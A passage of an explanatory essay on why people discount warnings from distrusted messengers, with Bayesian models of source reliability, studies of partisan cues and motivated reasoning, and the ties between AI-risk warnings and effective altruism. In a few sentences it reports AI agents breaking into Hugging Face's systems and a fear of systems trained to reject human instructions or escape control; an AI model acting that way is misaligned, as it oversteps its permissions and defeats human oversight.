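The chatbot reduced agreement with the false claim by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 in the control group, by 0.93 points among people who had read a message about slanted training data, and by 0.86 points among those whose message also discussed Altman. The shorter message therefore cut the chatbot's persuasive effect by 23% (95% confidence interval 9% to 35%) and the longer one by 28% (16% to 40%). In the control group, 34.4% of people abandoned the false claim completely, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the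 longer message.

The general warning about bias made practically no difference, so people were apparently not reacting to the mere possibility that the chatbot was unreliable. However, the partisan messages were also more specific and gave a reason for the bias. Adding the facts about Altman to the partisan message made a difference of only 0.07 points, well within the margin of error, so the experiment cannot show that a founder's politics matter once people already believe the system leans the other way. The experiment did not test the facts about Altman alone.

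Republicans in the control group were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against them. Even so, the messages reduced persuasion in both parties, with no statistically significant difference between them.

In the transcripts, people who saw the longer message wrote more and argued more with the chatbot, but they were not noticeably more dismissive. DiGiuseppe and Robison interpret this as partisans defending their side, which would bring the result close to identity-protective cognition. That interpretation fits less well with the finding that the effect was not detectably larger among strong partisans or people who particularly disliked the other party, since they should have felt the most threatened. Someone who simply wanted to avoid being misled might also question a slanted source more closely.

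The experiment measured beliefs right after one short conversation, with one family of models and an American online sample. Participants had also seen the message about bias just before the conversation, when its effect was probably strongest. Even with the longer message, nearly three-quarters of the chatbot's effect remained. A warning from a distrusted messenger may therefore lose a substantial part of its effect and still persuade some people.

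The results could differ from those of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand because the two designs differ in many ways, including the use of a conversation and the focus on false beliefs. But the contrast suggests that people can separate an argument from a leader's opinion more easily than from the person or system making it.

### Association as a cue

A messenger can become associated with a party without saying anything partisan about the subject at hand. In October 2020, the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. Floyd Zhang tested the effects in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023), an experiment with more than 4,000 Americans. Some read about the endorsement, and others read about the journal's new visual design.

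Trump supporters who read about *Nature*'s endorsement of Biden trusted the journal much less than those who did not. When Zhang offered participants *Nature* articles about COVID-19, these Trump supporters were substantially less likely to ask for the ones on vaccine efficacy. They also trusted scientists in general somewhat less. Among Biden supporters, the gains in trust were small and mostly not statistically significant. The endorsement had little effect on participants' opinions of either candidate.

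A warning about AI that people connect with effective altruism resembles this case in some ways. In both, the audience learns about a loyalty that has no direct bearing on the factual claim about a vaccine or an AI system's behaviour. Zhang's result also suggests that the damage could begin before anyone considers the argument, because people who distrust a source are less likely to look at what it has published. Some of the damage could also spread to experts who had no part in the association.

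The two cases differ considerably, though. *Nature* chose to endorse a candidate, so readers could fairly treat that choice as information about its editors, whereas critics may tie a researcher's warning to a movement she has never joined. Nearly every participant also knew Biden and had an opinion about him, while an association with a movement cannot affect people who have never heard of it. Finally, Zhang measured trust and interest in reading, but not whether Trump supporters became less convinced that vaccines work, and losing trust or interest does not necessarily change what people believe.

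In other experiments, a messenger's party changed both Republicans' and Democrats' trust in the messenger about three times as much as their support for the technology being discussed. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* (2025) concerns proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, another unfamiliar technology. On a scale from 0 to 10, Republicans' trust was 3.04 for a messenger from the other party and 4.07 for one from their own, while their support for the technology rose only from 3.48 to 3.85. Among Democrats, trust rose by 1.26 points and support by 0.41.

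In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Americans discuss a political issue with a chatbot that presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican. They varied the chatbot's party independently of whether it agreed with the participant. Participants felt warmer towards the other party when its chatbot agreed with them, and cooler towards their own party when its chatbot disagreed. Neither kind of chatbot meaningfully changed their positions on the issue, and nearly all of the effects had disappeared when the researchers surveyed them again at least four weeks later.

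*Endorsements vs. information* tested messages about vaccination with health authorities during the COVID-19 pandemic. Endorsements from partisan figures often lowered people's intention to get vaccinated, and an endorsement from Trump polarised responses. Expert guidance and nonpartisan information often raised intentions and rarely polarised responses. Adding a political ally's endorsement to a warning may therefore do more harm than leaving politics out.

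A political leader can still sometimes change minds on a contested subject. Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst (2023), in *Is it the Message or the Messenger?*, played people speeches for and against immigration by Barack Obama and Trump, and compared them with recordings of an actor reading the same words. The leader's identity had an effect beyond the words only when he gave an unexpected message to supporters of his own party.

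### How climate change became a party issue

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour. Tappin and Hewitt point out in *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment* that perhaps hundreds of survey experiments have shown that party cues influence opinions, but researchers know little about how long the influence lasts. News coverage repeats the same cues for years, and climate change is a long-running example of what can happen.

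Republicans and Democrats did not always disagree sharply about global warming. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula examined thousands of American news stories for *Party Elites or Manufactured Doubt?* (2018) and found that politicians had a much larger presence in mainstream coverage than the organised sceptics who, along with fossil-fuel companies, are often said to have caused the divide by spreading doubt about the science. As the issue became more prominent, the coverage became more partisan, and much of it featured Democrats urging action.

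Merkley and Stecula's *Party Cues in the News* (2021) compared the timing of these cues with polls on climate scepticism. It found more support for the idea that Republican voters were reacting against Democratic politicians than for the idea that they were following Republican ones. Messages from Democratic politicians came before increases in scepticism among Republicans. Voters who knew little about climate science could learn from the news that climate change was a Democratic cause, and some of them became more sceptical.

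If that is right, a risk can become a party issue without an organised campaign to deny it. Prominent supporters on one side may be enough, even if they are all sincere and report the science accurately. More coverage would not necessarily help, because more people would also learn which side has taken up the cause.

However, timing is weaker evidence than random assignment. Democratic politicians spoke more about climate change when the government was considering new laws, so Republicans may have been reacting to the prospect of regulation or higher energy prices. Conservative media and talk radio also interpreted Democratic warnings for their audiences, and counts based on mainstream news can understate their role. The findings make it plausible that Democratic cues accounted for much of the Republican reaction, but they don't rule out a large contribution from the sceptics.

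Party cues also reach some people more than others. *Understanding Public Opinion in Debates over Biomedical Research* (2014) reviews earlier research in which college-educated Republicans and Democrats tended to disagree more than those without college degrees once party leaders had taken opposing sides. Educated people are better at recognising the cues and at finding arguments for the position they adopt. On a new risk, a division may therefore appear first among the people who follow politics most closely, before the rest of the public notices that the parties disagree.

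## Is discounting a distrusted messenger a bias or a reasonable inference?

People who discount a warning from someone they distrust may be protecting their standing in a group, or they may be treating him as any careful person treats an unreliable witness. To tell which, it helps to know how far someone who cared only about accuracy would discount the same warning. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a simple model of this, which Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, later compared with how people behave. The listener starts with three numbers:

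- h is the probability she gave the danger before she heard the warning.
- r is the probability that the source is reliable, which means that he warns if the danger is real and stays silent if it is not.
- a is the probability that an unreliable source warns anyway, whatever the facts.

If the danger is real, a warning can reach her in two ways. The source may be reliable, with probability r, or he may be unreliable and warn anyway, with probability (1 − r)a. If there is no danger, only an unreliable source will warn. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives her new belief in the danger:

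P(danger | warning) = h(r + (1 − r)a) / [h(r + (1 − r)a) + (1 − h)(1 − r)a]

The denominator is the total probability of hearing a warning, and it simplifies to rh + (1 − r)a. Her new trust in the source is the share of that total that comes from a reliable one:

P(reliable | warning) = rh / [rh + (1 − r)a]

Suppose a listener thinks the danger has a 10% chance of being real and the source has a 50% chance of being reliable. She expects a reliable source to warn only when the danger is real, and an unreliable one to warn half the time regardless. In 1,000 such situations, the source is reliable in 500 and gives 50 warnings, all of them true. In the other 500, the source is unreliable and gives 250 warnings, 25 of them true. She therefore hears 300 warnings, of which 75 are true and 50 come from a reliable source. When she hears a warning, her belief in the danger rises from 10% to 25%, while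 her trust in the source falls from 50% to about 17%.

The table compares her with two other listeners who also start at h = 0.10.

| How the listener sees the source | r | a | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the danger afterwards | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May well be reliable, otherwise warns half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Probably unreliable, and then warns half the time | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
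| May well be reliable, and rarely raises alarms | 0.5 | 0.05 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

The listeners in the top two rows heard the same words, started with the same view of the danger, and had no preferred answer. They still ended up 13 percentage points apart because one trusted the source more.

The bottom row shows how much depends on a, which has little to do with honesty. The staff of a charity founded to warn about AI may believe everything they say, but they would probably also issue warnings if the danger were small. Many accusations against warners linked to effective altruism amount to claims that r is low or a is high. When the speaker loses something by giving the warning, a is lower.

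The general and the charity director from the radio example also fit the model. The general's probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 correspond to r = 0.5 and a = 0.2, and the director's 0.9 and 0.8 to r = 0.1 and a = 0.89. If the machine-shop owner starts at 0.10, she should move to 0.40 after hearing the general and to 0.11 after hearing the director.

### Why a surprising warning costs trust

In the model, trust falls whenever h is smaller than a. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe very unlikely will therefore usually think less of whoever predicts one. She should not then use her lowered trust to discount the same warning again, since that would count her surprise twice.

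In an experiment by Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman, people accepted a scientist as an expert when his conclusion suited their worldview. Identity protection is one explanation, but a listener with no stake in the matter would also think less of a stranger whose conclusion seemed improbable to her.

Collins and colleagues tested whether people's judgments of a claim and its source affect each other. In one online experiment, 99 people rated how convincing a claim was from 0 to 10, then learned who had made it and rated it again. For example, either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict claimed that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough. Reliable sources raised the ratings by an estimated 1.84 points, and unreliable ones lowered them by 0.72. Another 131 people rated a source's reliability before and after hearing its claim. Expected claims raised this rating by 0.45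 points, and unexpected ones lowered it by 1.12.

The researchers repeated both experiments with a different group of online participants. The effects of the source on the claim were larger than before, at +2.23 and −1.73. But unexpected claims lowered perceived reliability by only 0.20 points, too little to distinguish from no effect. The evidence that an unexpected claim makes its source seem less reliable is therefore mixed.

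The drop in belief after an unreliable source speaks does not fit Bovens and Hartmann's model. The worst possible source in that model warns at random, so its warning leaves belief unchanged rather than lowering it. A rival model by Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere allows for sources who are wrong more often than chance, and a listener should believe the opposite of what such sources say. Collins and colleagues conclude that people sometimes treat sources this way.

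For a warning to count as evidence against the danger, the charity director would have to be more likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is. That is a strong thing to believe about someone who warns of AI risk. Participants may just have found a claim less "convincing" from a drug addict, without coming to believe the opposite. There is one respectable reason to feel reassured by a warning, though. If a well-funded advocate offers only weak arguments, a listener may reasonably infer that he has no better ones.

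### Many warnings from one network

How much weight several warnings deserve depends on whether their sources would all be wrong together. Suppose the listener from the top row of the table (h = 0.10, r = 0.5, a = 0.5) hears three warnings.

| Who gives the three warnings | Belief in the danger |
|---|---|
| Three people whose reliability is unrelated | 0.75 |
| Three people who are all reliable or all unreliable, but who each decide separately whether to warn | 0.50 |
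| One person and two others who repeat what he said | 0.25 |

If three sources are independently reliable or unreliable, each warning triples the odds of danger, so three warnings raise them from 1 to 9 to 3 to 1. If the sources are instead all reliable or all unreliable together, the likelihood ratio for the three warnings is (r + (1 − r)a³) / ((1 − r)a³), where r is the probability that the sources are reliable and a is the probability that an unreliable source gives a warning whether or not the danger is real. When r and a are both 1/2, this ratio is 9 instead of 27, and the three warnings raise the odds only to 1 to 1.

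People who read the same papers and depend on the same donors probably fall between the bottom two rows. Someone who counts fifty signatures from such a group as fifty independent opinions will worry too much. But she will worry too little if she assumes that every scientist who reaches the movement's conclusion belongs to it.

Independent agreement can also restore trust. The first warning cuts the listener's trust in its source from 0.50 to 0.17, but a second, independent warning raises it to 0.33 and a third brings it back to 0.50. Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Testimony*, describe a stronger effect, in which an implausible report from several independent witnesses can earn more confidence than a plausible one, because unreliable witnesses are unlikely to hit on the same strange story by chance. In experiments, people lose trust in the source of an unlikely claim, regain it as others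 confirm the claim, and lose some again when they learn that the sources belong to the same school of thought.

### When the same evidence drives people apart

So far the listeners have changed their beliefs by different amounts but in the same direction. Psychologists had often cited cases where people move in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence as proof of bias. In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) asked when this could happen to accurate reasoners. It can happen if the evidence depends both on whether the hypothesis is true and on something else the two people disagree about, such as whether researchers are biased. If the evidence depends only on whether the hypothesis is true, and both people agree on how, their beliefs cannot move in opposite directions.

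Jern and colleagues illustrate this with a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read one study finding that it deters crime and another finding that it does not, and both groups became more certain of their original view. In the illustration, Alice, a supporter, is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime but thinks that most experts probably disagree with her. She also assumes that when the experts are wrong, their bias makes their studies no better than a coin toss. Bob, an opponent, is 80% sure that it does not deter crime. He also thinks that most experts probably disagree with him, and he makes the same assumption about their bias. Because each can attribute the unwelcome result to bias, reading both studies should raise Alice's confidence in deterrence to about 88% and lower Bob's from 20% to about 12%, given the figures in the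 paper.

Jern and colleagues do not claim that the 1979 participants reasoned like this. To see whether people can, they gave 417 online participants a medical puzzle with two contradictory test results. They arranged the information so that correct reasoning would make some participants surer of their initial diagnosis and others less sure. Among those who should have become surer, 43% did so when the researchers pointed out that the tests couldn't both be right, compared with 22% in a control group. Without that reminder, the most common response was to become less sure, which was wrong. People moved in the right direction on average, but many did not, even though the question had nothing to do with their identity.

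*Rational Irrationality* applies similar models to experimental data on climate opinion. A good fit shows that polarisation could have come from accurate reasoning, but the assumptions that produce the fit may be prejudices.

These models do not justify every kind of polarisation. Dorst, in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, points out that a standard Bayesian cannot predict which way her own beliefs will move. The listener in the top row of the first table has a 30% chance of hearing a warning, which would take her to 0.25, and a 70% chance of hearing nothing, which would take her to about 0.04. The weighted average is 0.10, where she began. If she can tell in advance that she will be less worried after the director's interview whatever he says, she is not following Bayes' rule. Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* that predictable shifts can also be rational, but he has to give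 up the standard assumptions to do so.

Estimating r is harder. The best guide would be a track record, but nobody has one for predicting human extinction. Listeners may instead trust a source more when its claims fit what they already believe. In computer simulations, agents who revise their trust this way are hardly more accurate than agents whose trust never changes. If the agents who revise their trust start out mildly trusting a source that is usually wrong, they generally fail to discover that it is. Begby, in *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers*, argues that people in such situations need not be individually irrational, although the resulting echo chambers are often bad for the group.

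Bayes' rule therefore cannot show that someone's starting level of trust was justified. The machine-shop owner may apply the rule correctly to a value of r that comes entirely from her dislike of effective altruists. If identity-protective cognition affects how she treats the director, it could do so when she decides how much to trust him, before she makes any inference.

### Do people who reason better polarise more?

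Some of the best-known evidence for bias comes from an arithmetic problem. *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) gave 1,111 American adults a table of results from an invented study and asked what it showed. For some of them, the study tested a new skin cream. Suppose that 200 patients who used the cream got better and 80 got worse, while among those who didn't use it 100 got better and 20 got worse. Then 71% of the users got better, compared with 83% of the others. But a hurried reader notices that 200 is more than 80, or more than 100, and decides that the cream works. The researchers chose their own numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer.

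Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the results of a study on whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime. Depending on the version, the correct answer was that crime fell or that it rose. Across all versions, 59% of participants gave the wrong answer.

Highly numerate participants disagreed more along political lines about the handgun data than less numerate ones, the opposite of what we would expect if political disagreement about facts came from poor reasoning. Among the highly numerate, those whose politics favoured the correct answer were 45 percentage points (±14) more likely to find it than those whose politics favoured the wrong one. Among the less numerate, the gap was 25 points (±10). The skin-cream versions produced no meaningful partisan gap. Kahan and colleagues infer that numerate people did the difficult calculation mainly when the quick answer was unwelcome.

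These participants had the figures in front of them and only had to say what the figures showed, so distrust of a messenger is a less natural explanation here than in the studies of experts and advocates.

The finding about numerate people has not held up well. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) used a large sample and found that people favoured answers that suited their politics, but it found no good evidence that this tendency grew with numeracy as Kahan and colleagues had described. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues gave 746 western Europeans a similar problem about immigration and also found bias without greater polarisation among the numerate. The original estimate was also imprecise, since the difference between the two gaps was 20 points, plus or minus 16.

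People seem to misread unwelcome figures, but it is doubtful that skill with numbers makes this worse. The difficulty of the problem also matters. Lindholm, Isohanni and Svenson (2023) found in *Motivated Numeracy* that people's initial conclusions followed their ideology, but that the bias dropped significantly when the problem was simplified.

Even the misreading may come from prior beliefs rather than group loyalty. A shopkeeper rechecks the till only when the total looks wrong. Someone who expects gun bans to reduce crime likewise has a reason to recheck a table that seems to show the opposite. She will catch more of her mistakes when the result looks wrong to her than when it looks right, even if group loyalty plays no part.

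### Separating motive from trust

Druckman and McGrath's 2019 review, *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, raises a similar objection about trust in sources. To answer it, researchers need a situation in which people seeking accuracy would behave differently from people defending their group.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argued in 2020 that the usual experiments do not isolate the effect of political motivation. Researchers randomly assign participants to see information that favours Democrats or Republicans, then attribute the difference in the two parties' reactions to political motivation. But they cannot randomly assign people to a party, and Democrats and Republicans also differ in whom they trust and what they already believe about guns or the climate. The experiments show that the information caused the reactions, but not why the two parties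 reacted differently.

The same three researchers tried to separate these influences in *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2021) by measuring and controlling for what people already believed about the fact in question. Political identity still affected how people judged the evidence. More sophisticated thinkers were not more influenced by their identity, but they did rely more on their earlier beliefs. These results weaken Kahan's account of skilled reasoners but support his broader claim that identity matters. That support is limited because some of the apparent effect of identity could come from earlier beliefs that the survey measured imperfectly, or from differences in trust that it may have missed.

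The economist Michael Thaler devised a cleverer test in *The Fake News Effect* (2024). He asked people to estimate politically charged quantities, choosing a figure they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the true value was higher or lower than their estimate, and judged whether the message came from a source that was always right or one that was always wrong. Since they considered both messages equally probable, neither should have affected their trust in its source, but they trusted the source more when its message suited their politics.

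That is good evidence that motive can affect trust in a messenger, because differing beliefs about the facts cannot easily explain it. But the evidence depends on people giving an honest and fairly precise midpoint. The messages also came from anonymous sources, so the experiment does not show how much motive adds when people already know and dislike the speaker. The research as a whole makes it likely that motive plays some part in discounting, but differences in earlier beliefs and trust could still explain much of any partisan gap.

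### Do the left and the right do this equally?

*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2019) pooled 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants. The experiments tested whether people judged otherwise similar information more favourably when it supported their own side. The average correlation between information supporting a participant's side and being judged favourably was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, a negligible difference.

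Jonathan Baron and John Jost disputed this in *False Equivalence* (2019), objecting that most of the experiments had no correct answer against which to measure bias. A person with well-founded beliefs should be more sceptical of evidence against them, so two groups could react equally strongly even though only one is unreasonable. Baron and Jost also cited other research suggesting that conservatives are more dogmatic and less inclined to reflective thinking.

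Their objection about correct answers is persuasive, but it also applies to claims of conservative bias that rest on the same kind of experiment. The safer conclusion from the meta-analysis is that both sides react to congenial information in similar ways, whatever the reason. DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot experiment fits this conclusion, since telling people that ChatGPT leaned towards the other party made it less persuasive to both Democrats and Republicans. There is little reason to expect only conservatives to discount a warning from a messenger they distrust.

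### The laboratory-leak hypothesis

Commentators often cite the early reaction to the COVID-19 laboratory theory as a case of people on the left discounting a claim because they distrusted the messenger. In early 2020, the Republican senator Tom Cotton and later President Trump suggested that the virus might have come from a laboratory in Wuhan, China. That February, 27 scientists published a letter in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories" that the virus did not have a natural origin, and many news reports treated the laboratory theory as debunked. This began to change in May 2021, when 18 scientists argued in *Science* that both explanations remained viable and President Biden ordered a new intelligence review. Some journalists later acknowledged that their opinion of Trump had made them too quick to reject the theory.

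The laboratory-leak theory of COVID-19 is a disputed example because the origin of the virus remains unresolved. American intelligence agencies have reached different conclusions, mostly with low confidence, and many virologists think the virus probably spread from animals at a Wuhan market. Scientists who rejected the laboratory theory in 2020 also had reasons unrelated to Trump, including features of the virus's genome and the natural origin of earlier outbreaks. Some versions of the theory claimed that the virus was engineered as a weapon, which was much less plausible than an accidental leak, and critics did not always distinguish between the two.

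On this model, someone who thought that Trump would blame a Chinese laboratory whatever the facts had good reason to learn almost nothing when he did, and should have kept roughly the belief she had before. It would have been a mistake for her to become more confident that the virus was natural because Trump said otherwise, since that would treat him as a source who is wrong more often than chance.

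Trust in the other side needed scrutiny too. Peter Daszak, who organised the *Lancet* letter, led an organisation that had funded research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and the journal published a fuller statement of his interests only in June 2021. Readers who had known this earlier could reasonably have given his reassurance less weight. They could also have considered that the outbreak began in a city with a laboratory that studied bat coronaviruses. This was far from proof of a laboratory origin, but readers could confirm it without trusting Trump.

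### Evidence that doesn't depend on the messenger

Bovens and Hartmann's basic model covers warnings where the listener has only the speaker's word. People who warn about AI often offer evidence too. Suppose the charity director cites a published test result for an AI system that several unconnected laboratories have confirmed, and that this result is four times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. A listener who started with a probability of 0.10 that the danger is real, and who gave the director's own opinion no weight, should still move to 0.31, because the director's reputation is no reason to ignore a result that other people have confirmed.

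An advocate may mention the alarming tests and leave out the reassuring ones. If she suspects he has done this, she should treat the result he cites as weaker evidence than it looks. She may also be unable to judge the test herself and need someone she trusts to examine it, in which case she has to estimate r and a again for that person. And she doesn't have time to follow up every alarm from people she has good reason to doubt.

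But if she decides not to check, she has learned nothing that should make her less worried than before. If she already thought her workshop had a 10% chance of burning down, she would hardly feel safer on learning that the neighbour who warned her about the wiring was a fool.

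## How did warnings about AI become tied to effective altruism?

How much a listener should discount a warning from someone linked to effective altruism depends partly on what the links are. Many of these links are easy to trace because the movement's largest funder publicly explained its grants and disclosed which of the people involved shared a house.

*How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces effective altruism to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. The public mostly heard about malaria nets, but some early members were already worried about AI. In 2012 MacAskill wrote on an online forum that, for anyone who took the arguments about existential risk seriously, reducing it mattered far more than relieving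 poverty. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* dates the movement's open shift toward AI to 2016, when Open Philanthropy, the movement's main funder, made AI safety a priority and the effective altruism careers organisation 80,000 Hours called AI the world's most pressing problem.

### Grants, founders and fellows

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In March 2017, it announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and shared responsibility for overseeing its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy expected this role to do more good than the money, and hoped that working closely with a leading laboratory would raise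 the profile and legitimacy of research on AI risk. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI safety grants combined, by one critic's count (Hoffman, 2017, *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*). Effective altruism's biggest early investment in AI safety therefore went to an organisation trying to build advanced AI. In October 2017, Open Philanthropy gave $3.75 million, an eighth as much, to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had been warning about AI for much longer.

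The Amodeis left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype founder and EA donor, led its first funding round of $124 million, and Moskovitz also invested. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, supplied about $500 million the following year. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, cites a *Time* report that found deep EA ties among Anthropic's early staff and funders, but adds that neither Amodei has identified as an effective altruist. According to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), people regard Dario Amodei as a key figure in the movement's early days, though he now distances himself from it. Daniela Amodei has since married Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic. The philosopher Émile Torres calls the company "basically an EA organization". That seems too strong for a business in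 which Amazon and Google have invested billions, but the personal ties are close enough that denying the label does little to show the company is separate from the movement.

Open Philanthropy also paid for expertise in Washington. It was the first funder of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains people in AI or biotechnology and places them for a year or two in Senate offices, federal departments and think tanks. In October 2023, Bordelon (2023) reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows, some of whom were already involved in negotiations over AI legislation.

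### How the press explained a boardroom fight

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days he had his job back. Two of the four directors who removed him had EA ties. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley sat on the board of a leading EA charity. Many journalists described the affair as a clash between people who feared AI and people who wanted to build it faster. Ped30's *Two strikes against 'effective altruism'* (2023), a blog post that relayed *Wall Street Journal* coverage less than a week after the dismissal, reflects the mood, with FTX presumably the first strike.

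Later accounts fit that story poorly. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI and concluded in March 2024 that the board had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Toner later said that Altman had withheld information from directors and misled them, including about the company's safety processes. EA ideas may still have played a part, since OpenAI published only a summary of the review, and directors who fear a catastrophe may be quicker to dismiss a chief executive they can't trust. But someone who followed the news only that week could easily have concluded that effective altruists had nearly destroyed OpenAI because they feared extinction.

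### Warners outside the movement

People warned about machines escaping human control half a century before effective altruism existed. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* that people might give a machine the wrong purpose and find it too fast to stop.

Among living researchers, the clearest case is Geoffrey Hinton, who shared computing's Turing Award for his work on neural networks and later won a Nobel Prize. He left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and he attributed his change of mind to how capable the systems had become. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, began issuing similar warnings that year. Open Philanthropy later helped fund LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded in 2025. In 2016, Open Philanthropy had also given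 about $5.5 million to a new research centre led by Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, but Russell had published a warning with the physicist Stephen Hawking in 2014. A grant can't explain a warning that came before it, although it may affect how often the researcher repeats that warning. These researchers' eminence doesn't settle whether they are right. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks fears of extinction are badly mistaken.

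In May 2023 Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The Center for AI Safety organised the statement and had received money from Open Philanthropy, but the signatories came from many fields. Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* mocks one of them, the environmental writer Bill McKibben, who explained that he had seen people ignore early warnings about the climate. To many conservatives, McKibben is as much an out-group messenger as any effective altruist.

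David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser and is a leading critic of effective altruism, has voiced a version of the worry himself. He has said that a company could create a "Frankenstein" by training a superintelligent system to see itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions. He directed this at Anthropic, whose warnings he calls hype, but people who warn about misalignment have a similar fear of systems that reject their makers' instructions.

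Some of the critics' charges are about whether the danger is real, and others are about whether the people warning of it are honest. Evidence that these people share funding affects how many separate opinions their warnings count as. Some complaints are only about what kind of people they are.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

The best-known case from the left is *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), by Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in facial recognition, and Émile Torres, who once supported longtermism. They argue that the pursuit of human-level AI grew out of a family of ideologies, including effective altruism, with roots in twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, people who promise utopia from AI and people who warn of extinction share an exaggerated belief in its future power, which flatters AI companies and draws attention away from exploited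 workers, biased systems and the concentration of power.

The argument is strongest where attention is limited. A senator's office may have only one technology adviser, and if a funder worried about extinction pays that adviser, the office may never work on a bill on facial recognition. Bordelon reported that critics feared this. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, imagines a country that ignores the risk of drones hitting passenger jets and spends its money on bloggers who worry about superintelligent dogs learning to fly them. The computer scientist Cal Newport goes further and says that believing in superintelligence causes harm now. He blames OpenAI's obsession with it for the reckless experiments that led the company's AI agents to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

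The best direct evidence suggests that talk of existential risk has not distracted the public from AI's immediate harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. The experiments measured public concern, so they don't show whether talk of extinction distracts legislators or foundations that fund research. Some policies, such as independent testing before release, could reduce both immediate and catastrophic harms.

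The charge that AI risk is a distraction is about priorities and has little bearing on whether the danger exists. Greenwood's comparison works because nobody thinks dogs will fly drones. If AI had even a few per cent chance of killing everyone, attention to it would hardly be a distraction. The critics therefore need a separate argument that the danger is remote, and Gebru and Torres don't fully provide one. They say nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, which is a reason to think building one would be unsafe.

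### Can a company profit from frightening people?

For more than a year, Sacks has accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) quotes him in May 2025 saying that loss of control and mass unemployment were "legitimate things to worry about", but had been hyped far beyond the evidence because the company had an agenda. That October, he called the agenda "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and blamed Anthropic for state laws that he said were hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). In August 2026, he attacked a proposed body that would test AI models before release as a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. By September,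 he was including EA-linked organisations in a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

The conservative broadcaster Erick Erickson argues in *The Resurgent Doomers* that Anthropic also has a financial motive. He says the company, which is preparing to sell shares to the public and spending heavily on chips and data centres, wants Washington to hold back its competitors before open-source models catch up.

This account can be true even if nobody is lying. In Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, the economist Robin Hanson says that many effective altruists think a few closely watched companies would be safer than many. An executive could sincerely believe this and also own shares in one of the few. He would then have both a safety reason and a financial reason to support the same law, and he might not know which had persuaded him.

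Whether he would gain depends on how the law is written. Suppose that compliance costs every covered company $20 million a year.

| Company's annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue if everyone is covered | Cost if companies below $500 million are exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| $40 million | 50% | None |

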